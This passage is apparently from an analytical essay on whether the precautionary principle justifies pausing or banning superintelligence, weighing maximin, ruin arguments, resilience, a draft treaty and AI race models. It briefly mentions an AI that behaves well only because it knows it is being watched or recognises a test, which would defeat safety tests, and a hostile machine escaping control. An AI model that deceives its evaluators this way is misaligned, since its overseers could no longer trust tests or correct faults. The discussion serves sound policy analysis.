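| Nobody has shown that the harm is impossible | Yes. Even Thorstad does not argue that a singularity is physically impossible |
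| "Plausible indications" of a potential risk (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2011) | Probably, because AI is already speeding up AI research |
| Credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat (the economist Alan Randall, 2011) | Disputed. The evidence for faster research is good, but the evidence for a hostile superintelligence is much weaker |
| The harm is more likely than not | Only on the highest estimates |
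| Conclusive proof | No |

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, argues in a post that AI surely meets the harm condition but doubts that it meets the evidence condition, and concludes that the principle probably gives little help. The computer scientist Michael Winikoff (2017) required stronger evidence. He argued that real risks, such as an asteroid impact, are known to be possible, usually because they have happened before. He called superintelligence "completely speculative" and said people could equally well worry about cats developing telepathy and taking over the world.

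If only risks with a precedent counted, nuclear weapons would have been dismissed until 1945. The comparison to telepathic cats was fairer in 2017, when advocates of caution had little besides arguments. No company is spending billions to make cats telepathic, but several are trying to automate AI research, and at least one has measured some success.

### Maximin and the effect of one more column

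Philosophers often make the principle precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using it requires ranking the possible outcomes but not estimating their probabilities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology for which regulators should use maximin, so long as the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", a condition that does require a judgement about probability.

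The table uses invented values to apply maximin to a singularity. Zero means life goes on roughly as it does now, and −1,000 means extinction. Safeguards slow the work a little, but they let part of humanity survive if the machine is hostile.

| | No explosion | Benign explosion | Hostile explosion | Worst of these three | Benign explosion, with another disaster on its way | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
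| Build fast | 10 | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Build with safeguards | 8 | 90 | −600 | −600 | 60 | −600 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If only the first three possibilities are considered, maximin favours halting. It would still favour halting if a benign explosion were worth a million times as much, or if a hostile one were extremely unlikely.

If an engineered pandemic would kill everyone unless a benign superintelligence stopped it, halting would also have a worst outcome of −1,000, and maximin would favour building with safeguards. The recommendation would change because someone thought of another possibility, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Good raised a similar possibility when he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

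The new verdict is fragile as well. If the safeguards might fail completely, the worst outcome of building with them is also extinction, and all three options tie. A common tiebreaker is to compare the second-worst outcomes. Their invented values are 10 for building fast, 8 for building with safeguards and 0 for halting, so building fast wins.

According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), people cannot even list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI. If so, nobody can complete the decision table, and the verdict depends on when people stop adding events to it. The paper recommends that analysts imagine catastrophes systematically, which would help if they also imagined the catastrophes that might follow from halting AI development.

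An alternative rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. Regret is the gap between what a person gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the first three possibilities, the largest regret is 1,000 for building fast, 600 for building with safeguards and 100 for halting, so it also favours halting. But if a benign explosion were worth more than 600, the rule would favour building with safeguards. On the figures in Bostrom's 2026 paper, people alive today have about 40 years of life to lose and 1,360 to gain, so minimax regret favours building, while maximin still favours a halt.

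The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks maximin captures what precaution means. His example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or have no effect, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours treating it, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Maximin can thus count against a protective measure that might fail and also do harm, as some measures against a singularity might.

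### Whether a singularity meets Gardiner's conditions

Hardly anyone thinks maximin is sensible everywhere. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin gives up a possible 15 to avoid a slightly worse minimum. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
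- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Sunstein quotes Gardiner's illustration in *‘We simply do not know’*, a later discussion of uncertainty in regulation. One option leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

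A singularity clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since building a superintelligence might lead to extinction. But the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and halting provides an acceptable minimum only if no other disaster is coming that a superintelligence would have prevented.

The condition about probabilities also seems to hold, but an advocate who relies on it can't also claim that the chance of disaster is at least 1 percent, because that claim requires some information about probabilities. Sunstein calls having such partial information bounded uncertainty, and it sometimes makes maximin unnecessary. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it whatever the probabilities within that range. This reasoning doesn't work for a singularity, where both the possible loss and the possible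 gain range from nothing to something enormous.

People can also be cautious without going as far as maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to attend to the worst case. The first is that when nobody can give sharp probabilities, we should act as if they are unfavourable. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is between 0.2 and 20 percent would act as if it were 20. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Both approaches seem better suited to a singularity than maximin, because they count it as a benefit when a safeguard makes disaster less likely, while maximin counts a safeguard only if it rules out the worst outcome entirely.

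Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest to meet. He thought climate policy met it because the world economy could afford to stabilize emissions. Sunstein disagrees even about climate, and says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that maximin becomes trivial if the condition holds, since everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Jonathan Aldred replies that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. People who hold this view about extinction can accept that the gains are huge and still apply maximin. For everyone else, whether maximin applies depends on the remedy, because a delay of a few years gives up much less of what a benign superintelligence could offer than a permanent halt, which gives up all of it.

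The remaining condition, that the outcomes be realistic, runs into a problem that *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes for AI welfare. Many people want to take precautions for any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient, but under deep uncertainty nobody can say with confidence whether an AI meets that threshold. Similarly, if "realistic" means "above some minimum probability", people need the probabilities that Gardiner's rule assumes they lack.

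The philosopher David Resnik avoids this by separating plausibility from probability. He judges a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent, precision and simplicity, and allows that a plausible threat may be very unlikely to come about. A rapid acceleration of AI research is realistic by these criteria, since it has a known mechanism and people have measured its beginnings. The threat of a superintelligence that wants to remove humanity is coherent but has no precedent, and people who warn of it still cannot say precisely how it would come about. It is more realistic than it was when Gardiner wrote, but reasonable people can still disagree about whether it is realistic enough.

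Other philosophers doubt the whole approach. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, and that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. Martin Peterson had proved that no ranking of options can satisfy both a precautionary rule and several other reasonable-looking requirements. Defenders answered that his proof did not cover deep uncertainty or values that people cannot compare. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proof to both, which also weakens Aldred's reply.

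### Strong versions forbid every option

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating any risk of serious harm forbids both, along with everything in between. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. For example, they feel a loss from a new technology more strongly than an equal benefit they never receive.

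*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) applies the precautionary principle on behalf of machines. It recommends institutional safeguards for systems that pursue goals and model themselves, on the grounds that they might matter morally and "we cannot rule it out". Switching off a possibly hostile AI is a precaution for humanity, but it might wrong the AI. If the mere possibility of serious harm is enough to require precaution, the principle both requires switching the AI off and forbids it.

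Manson similarly argued that if the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to ban it, then the mere possibility that the ban will cause a catastrophe is enough to rule out the ban.

Hansson proposed tests for such arguments in a 2011 paper, "Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies", including whether the opposite effect is just as plausible and whether another cause could just as easily produce the same effect. If an argument passes these tests, Hansson takes it more seriously when the technology is novel, when its effects have no limit in space or time, and when it interferes with complex systems.

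The claim that a superintelligence might destroy humanity justifies very little by itself. It fails the test of opposite effects, because a superintelligence might also save humanity. Bostrom's argument that most goals would lead a machine to protect itself and acquire resources is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect harm. Advocates of building a superintelligence need a comparable reason to expect rescue. If advocates of caution can show that harm is more plausible than rescue, their argument has all the features that Hansson says should add to its weight.

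The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein with a consistency test. A version of the principle is usable only if it does not also advise against the precaution it recommends. Steel says people should choose the least demanding standard of evidence that passes this test, and then the least burdensome precaution that version supports. For a singularity, mere possibility is too low a standard because it rules out both building and halting.

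At a somewhat higher standard, the two dangers are no longer equal. Halting causes extinction only if a separate disaster arrives during the halt and a benign superintelligence is possible and would have been ready in time to prevent it. Anyone who expects such a rescue also concedes that superintelligence is realistic. A ten-year pause leaves humanity exposed only to the disasters of those ten years. The risks of a short delay therefore seem easier to dismiss than the risks of building, though a permanent halt would expose humanity to every later disaster as well.

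Randall would also require less evidence for remedies that are likely to help people learn more about the threat. This avoids paralysis, because weak evidence can justify studying the danger closely without justifying a ban.

Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes. As Druzin and colleagues point out, his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, he wanted regulators to allow a large margin of safety as cheaply as they could. The legal scholar John McGinnis, who draws on Sunstein's criticism, opposes regulating AI for existential risk. He argues that the benefits are certain, that there is no consensus about the danger, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Waiting makes sense if regulators will learn enough before the harm occurs, but in a fast intelligence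 explosion they might not.

### Whether ruin needs a separate rule

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ordinary risk management is fine for harm that stays local, but not for ruin, meaning a total and irreversible loss that spreads through a whole system. A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing. If each of n independent gambles has a chance p of ruin, the chance of being ruined at some point is

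1 − (1 − p)^n

If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is 1 percent after 100 gambles, 63 percent after 10,000 and over 99 percent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, and that anyone proposing an activity with such a risk should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

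The calculation is right, and it shows why a small risk from each new AI model may not be very reassuring. If every new model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one of 100 models would do so is almost 10 percent. But the risks may not be independent, since a company that has built 50 safe models may have learned something about building the next one safely. A benign superintelligence might also stop the risk from accumulating, either by making further risky models unnecessary or by preventing people from building them.

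Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as an infinite harm, because it lasts forever. Even a tiny probability of ruin then carries an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can offset. But if halting also has some chance of leading to extinction, its expected harm is infinite too, and comparing expected harms favors neither option.

Another argument by Taleb and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They hold that people should remove threats instead of adding new technology to counter them, because intervening in a complex system often causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. They compare using genetically modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The same objection applies to building a superintelligence to save humanity from a pandemic. It is convincing as long as there are safer ways to fight pandemics, but it would be less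 convincing for a disaster that only a superintelligence could stop.

They also argue that doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution. Suppose a lorry weighs 7 tonnes and engineers estimate that a bridge can carry 10. If their typical error is 1 tonne and errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the lorry is too heavy is about 0.1 percent. If the typical error is 4 tonnes, the chance is about 23 percent. By this reasoning, distrusting all the models of an intelligence explosion should not make someone feel safer. The argument is a good reply to people who merely find the models imprecise, but it has less force against Thorstad, who sees no good reason to expect explosive growth.

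Taleb and colleagues have not helped their case by using genetically modified crops as their main example. Sunstein remarks that these crops, along with nuclear power, now look badly out of date as examples of where to apply maximin. Taleb and colleagues would reply that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette does not make it safe. They are right that twelve years without disaster prove little, since even if the chance of ruin were one in 10,000 each year, there would be a 99.9 percent chance of getting through all twelve. But this also means that almost no experience could show them to be wrong, so their argument depends heavily on deciding beforehand which risks of ruin are genuine.

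### Agar's case for not worrying

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that fear of an improbable catastrophe should not delay the benefits of AI. He thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that wants humanity extinct with the claim that people could do little about such a machine if it existed. Agar accepts the second claim but finds no support for the first in Bostrom's thought experiments.

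Agar divides unsolved technical problems into those that people can reasonably expect to solve and those they cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody yet knew how to reach 600, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from, and cars passed that range by 2020. By contrast, no existing trend leads towards bringing a live Tyrannosaurus back from the Cretaceous. Agar places controlling a superintelligence in the first group. He argues that the solution will come from progress in AI, so delaying AI would also delay it.

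Agar argues that machines will become capable agents gradually. Watson, for example, could name Christchurch in a quiz but could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such machines clumsy agents. If one forms a bad goal, people will probably notice and can rewrite its program, much as parents correct a child, but with better access to the machine's mind than parents have to a child's. He therefore expects plenty of second chances, and he expects different AIs to keep one another in check.

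He concedes that continuing with AI raises the risk of extinction from zero to low, and compares this with a morning jog. Jogging slightly increases the chance of dying that morning but is still sensible because exercise has large benefits. For AI, the benefits he has in mind are better cancer treatment and help with climate change and poverty.

Taleb and colleagues had answered a similar comparison two years earlier, when they discussed the risk of crossing the road. One pedestrian's death does not spread to others, who can learn from it. Jogging also differs from AI because a jogger accepts a small risk of death to reduce a larger one. AI would offer humanity the same trade-off only if it lowered the overall risk of extinction, which a cure for cancer would not do.

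The comparison with batteries has a similar weakness. If better batteries arrive five years late, drivers have to stop more often, but a way to control a superintelligence may be useless if it arrives five years after the superintelligence. Agar gives good reasons to expect progress on both, but his argument requires the method of control to arrive before the superintelligence.

Druzin and colleagues also warn that humanity may not get a second chance. Agar has been largely right so far. AI has improved step by step, several companies have kept pace with one another, and developers have had many opportunities to correct their systems. But his argument assumes that machines will stay clumsy while people learn to correct them, and a machine that can lead AI research is no longer very clumsy. Developers must also notice a fault before they can correct it, and they would see no reason to correct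 an AI that, as Bostrom fears, behaves well only because it knows it is being watched.

Agar calls a hostile superintelligence "very improbable" but gives no figure. He compares worrying about one to worrying about an alien invasion, and says it is good that some people do. He does not object to reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and disagrees with Bostrom mainly about whether those steps should include delay.

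## What caution should consist of while specialists disagree

People who agree that a singularity calls for caution can still disagree about what to do, because the downsides of protective measures vary enormously. Some measures would be worth having even if the sceptics are right, while others would mean giving up much of what AI might offer for decades. The greater a measure's downsides, the stronger the evidence of danger has to be to justify it.

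Suppose a measure costs c, brings benefits b whatever happens, and would prevent an amount of harm s if a disaster were on its way. It is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above

(c − b) / s

The table applies this to three measures, using invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit whatever happens | Harm prevented if a disaster is coming | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
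| Job retraining | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety research | 10 | 8 | 200 | 1% |
| A long halt | 500 | 0 | 5,000 | 10% |

Retraining pays for itself, so it can be justified without estimating the probability of disaster. The case for a halt depends equally on that probability and on how well the halt works. If the halt prevented only 500 units of harm, disaster would have to be certain to justify it.

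### Measures that pay off without a singularity

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the legal scholar Edward Rubin (2020) starts from the problem that outsiders can no longer follow most technical fields, so policymakers can't judge for themselves when specialists disagree. Some experts think the singularity is imminent, and others think it is science fiction. Rubin advises governments to act before the experts agree, by adopting measures that would soften the crisis if it came and would bring immediate benefits, or do little harm, if it didn't.

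He takes the idea from climate change. By his account, specialists disagreed about that danger for about three decades. Governments could have spent that time on renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, which are useful whether or not the climate changes.

For the singularity, Rubin proposes comprehensive retraining to move unemployed people into service jobs, more money for the arts and other fulfilling pursuits, and an education that prepares people for leisure as well as work. Even these measures involve some forecasting. Retraining people for service jobs, for example, relies on a prediction that people will still do those jobs.

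Rubin is concerned with economic and political harm. He describes the singularity as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. He argues that if it arrived and nobody had prepared, inequality would grow exponentially, much of the workforce would become unemployable, and the disruption would almost certainly destroy democracy. All of this could happen without a machine escaping human control, and funding for the arts would not stop a machine that did escape.

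His method applies to loss of control better than his measures do. Fixing software flaws, for instance, stops human criminals and would also hinder a hostile AI. Customers already want AI systems that reliably follow instructions.

But the comparison with climate change is weaker here. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a railway saves reduces the warming a little, whereas a method that controls a superintelligence most of the time may be worth very little. act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, points out that most global problems become easier to solve once visible damage persuades people to cooperate, but that the damage from AGI might not be visible in time.

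### Safety research, monitoring and resilience

Research on controlling AI costs more than it returns in ordinary benefits, at least when it addresses faults that don't yet affect customers. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest judging any long-term AI policy partly by how much good safety work it would produce. They include in this work basic research on control methods that would still work on much more capable systems, and efforts to persuade developers to use those methods.

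Monitoring is useful because it helps people decide whether to go further. In his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom imagines safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stays the same between tests, a system with an 80 percent risk passes three tests less than 1 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for a system with a 20 percent risk and 73 percent for one with a 10 percent risk. Such tests would identify a very dangerous system but would do little to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They would also be useless if the people in charge ignored the results, or if the AI behaved well only because it recognized the test.

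Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the probabilities are too unreliable for policy, want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Their main proposal, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

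- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that defences need
- steps that help however AI develops
- steps that assume AI stays under human control

Steps that help however AI develops are Rubin's beneficial precaution under another name.

They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one dangerous model leaks, the policy has failed, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. According to the blogger Stephen Downes's summary, they also argue that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who are not directly responsible,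 and bypass the normal process of government.

The main objection to resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor consider is that it requires many more people to act. A government can regulate five AI companies more easily than it can get every hospital and water company to replace old software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, but warn that the alternative is harsher measures that work less well.

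More seriously, resilience is designed for harms a society can survive. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and a singularity is far from their median. They argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but by the same reasoning, relying on resilience could make things much worse if it doesn't. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognizable by 2035. But she argues that the question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and she thinks it might.

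Resilience would still help against some versions of a hostile AI, because at least early on, such a machine would have to exploit the same insecure computers and laboratories as a human attacker. Resilience is therefore a good first defence, but it can't replace a way of controlling a machine that no longer needs such weaknesses.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures. The ban would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to persuade most scientists before proceeding.

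Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that year. They argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. They want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. If they are right, almost any sacrifice is worth making to prevent extinction, so the case for the ban depends almost entirely on whether their near certainty is justified.

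A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute needs a weaker premise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, agree that the danger is severe, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

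- Nobody may train an AI using more than 10^24 calculations in total.
- Anyone training an AI with between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

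People could keep using existing AI, but the upper limit is below what some existing models needed to train, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would not be much of a threat at first.

The ban on research is needed because algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, after four years 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The ban is also the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but people can carry an idea for a better algorithm in their heads, and Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

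They admit that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They support the treaty because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

Bostrom argues that not building superintelligence is also dangerous. He compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise kill the patient, whereas many critics compare it to Russian roulette. If he is right, the comparison with nuclear power is incomplete, because closing a reactor does not leave people to die of diseases that the reactor would have cured. His argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would cure such diseases, and it mainly concerns people alive today.

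Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or the authority that enforces it might become tyrannical. The draft treaty would reduce some of these dangers, because it covers chips and algorithms and is meant to include every country. But this broad scope would make the ban harder to end, since no AI project would remain anywhere to show the benefits the world was missing.

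### When to act

Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready early. The longer they wait, the more likely it is that AI will speed up its own development, powerful chips will spread, and more factories will be able to make them. Any of these would make a ban harder to enforce. Bostrom, by contrast, worries that people will see an early pause as pointless and refuse to accept one later, when it would do more good.

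Governments can avoid part of this conflict by preparing for a pause without starting one. They could record where AI chips are and pass the necessary laws now, then use those powers only if the danger grew. Scher and colleagues also describe a version of their treaty that countries could introduce in stages.

Early safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually matter, an objection Karnofsky made to the Singularity Institute's work in 2012. In the invented example, if early research had only a one in ten chance of being relevant, it would prevent 20 units of harm on average instead of 200. The probability of disaster would then have to be 10 percent, not 1 percent, to justify the research. The objection has weakened since 2012 because researchers can now study systems that do part of AI research. Bostrom still expects only moderate progress until researchers can work on the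 systems that eventually matter.

His 2026 paper includes a formula for how long to wait before launching a superintelligence, if the aim is to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today:

waiting time = (1 / r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives the best waiting time in years, using his values of 2.5 percent for m₀ and about 0.07 percent for m₁.

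| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The strangest result is that when safety work is slow, people should launch at once even if the chance of extinction is 50 percent. Waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and 2.5 percent of people in the model would die during that year. When safety work is very fast, people should wait only briefly, because most of the danger soon disappears.

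But the death rate in the model is too high for such short waits. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same risk of death every year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 percent of humanity a year. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it will take many years to reach 2.5 percent. At 1 percent, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from about eight months to more than eight years. For a 50 percent risk, it rises from about nine years to about seventeen. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends a good deal on this simplification.

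In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have a system ready to launch, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Most of the gains come in the first weeks or months, and progress slows after about another year. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards human-level AI and then be prepared to pause before full deployment.

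A late pause is attractive because it lets people act on evidence about an actual machine. But someone has to be able to bear the delay. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, and he notes that today's leads are only a few months. Moving quickly to the point where the pause would begin could also use up the time needed to agree on a longer stop.

### Whether rivals would stop

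Vinge dismissed bans because he expected them only to ensure that someone else developed the technology first. Scher and colleagues write that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Researchers have recently used several models to study whether an agreement could change this.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose whether to speed up or hold back. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and a country that holds back while its rival speeds up has a chance x of arriving first. If either speeds up, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. Speeding up while the other holds back pays only if

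(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one in four, the left side is 20. The table shows the payoffs for a danger that causes a loss below 20 and for one that causes a loss above 20.

| Choices | If the shared danger costs 10 | If it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One speeds up | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower |
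| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

When the danger counts as a loss of 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the danger counts as a loss of 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. An agreement could then last if both countries recognize the danger and each can check what the other is doing.

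Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger would not stop a race that is already under way. The player who launches first pays a cost I and has a probability π of gaining a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

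second: −(1 − π)D

With π at 90 percent, V at 100, I at 10 and D at 1,000, launching loses 20 on average and coming second loses 100, so each player launches even though both expect to lose. If the catastrophe costs 5,000, the losses are 420 and 500, and launching first is still better by 80. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players launch at an expected loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

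Tan openly assumes, though, that if one player waits, the other launches. If waiting meant that nobody launched, it would be worth 0, and launching, which loses 20, would be the worse choice. The model therefore shows what follows if rivals won't stop, but it can't be evidence that they won't. It also compares launching and waiting at the same level of risk, although in Tan's own formula a later launch is safer because it allows more time for research.

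Tan's result is more worrying when developers trust themselves more than their rivals, because those who most fear a catastrophe may then have the strongest reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it loses 200 instead of 100 by coming second.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to launch too early. Governments could also require a deposit that a developer loses if it launches without an independent safety certificate. To be fully effective, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were extinction, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help. Inspections could reduce the pressure to rush early in a race,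 but near the end they might increase it if one side learned that the other was about to finish.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how dangerous AI must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If winning with a safe AI is worth W and losing control of it costs D, each side prefers to keep to a pause that the other is keeping once the chance of losing control exceeds

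W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent for leaders who think a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent for those who think it is 99 times as bad. A 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough only for leaders who think it is about 500 times as bad. A reader pointed out that some leaders may value victory very highly because they hope a superintelligence would keep them alive indefinitely, which would raise the threshold.

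Fear that a rival will win can also be a reason to seek an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the main supposed benefit of racing is to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage. A verified agreement could also prevent this, with less risk of catastrophe.

The race between companies is easier to influence, because one government can regulate all the companies in its country. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms in a large enough market race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, so mergers that a competition authority would normally oppose can make everyone safer.

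A country can also prepare for a rival that may not stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on Cold War strategy to recommend making America's AI industry more resilient instead of joining an all-out race. If this resilience also made coming second less harmful, it could help an agreement last. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, reducing the gap between first and second place from 80 to 30 lowers the gain from speeding up from 20 to 7.5. Even a danger that causes a loss of only 10 would then make holding back worthwhile for a country whose rival also holds back.

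## Whether it matters who counts as an expert

A government deciding whether to prepare for a pause needs some idea of how likely a disaster is. Few officials or voters can work that out themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Some sceptics think this is easy because they believe, wrongly, that the warnings come from famous outsiders while the people who build AI are not worried. That was close to the truth in 2009 but an exaggeration by 2015.

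### The charge that the warnings come from outsiders

In January 2015 Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in expressing concern about superintelligence. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) replied that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. The magazine had questioned four people: the two founders of the AI company Vicarious, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Musk had written that the leading AI companies had taken great steps to ensure safety, but Vicarious, in which he had invested, was doing nothing about superintelligence. This counts against Musk as a source, but it also gives little reassurance about safety.

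The law professor Ryan Calo made the charge more sharply in a 2017 draft. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quotes him as writing that claims of an AI apocalypse come "almost exclusively" from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field". The published version, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), is milder. It attributes the point to what "some say", and describes the people it names only as lacking work experience in AI. A footnote adds that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is among a "handful" of AI experts who share the worry. Calo also recalls events at which established computer scientists voiced some version of it. He is not an AI researcher, so he was largely passing on what AI researchers had told him.

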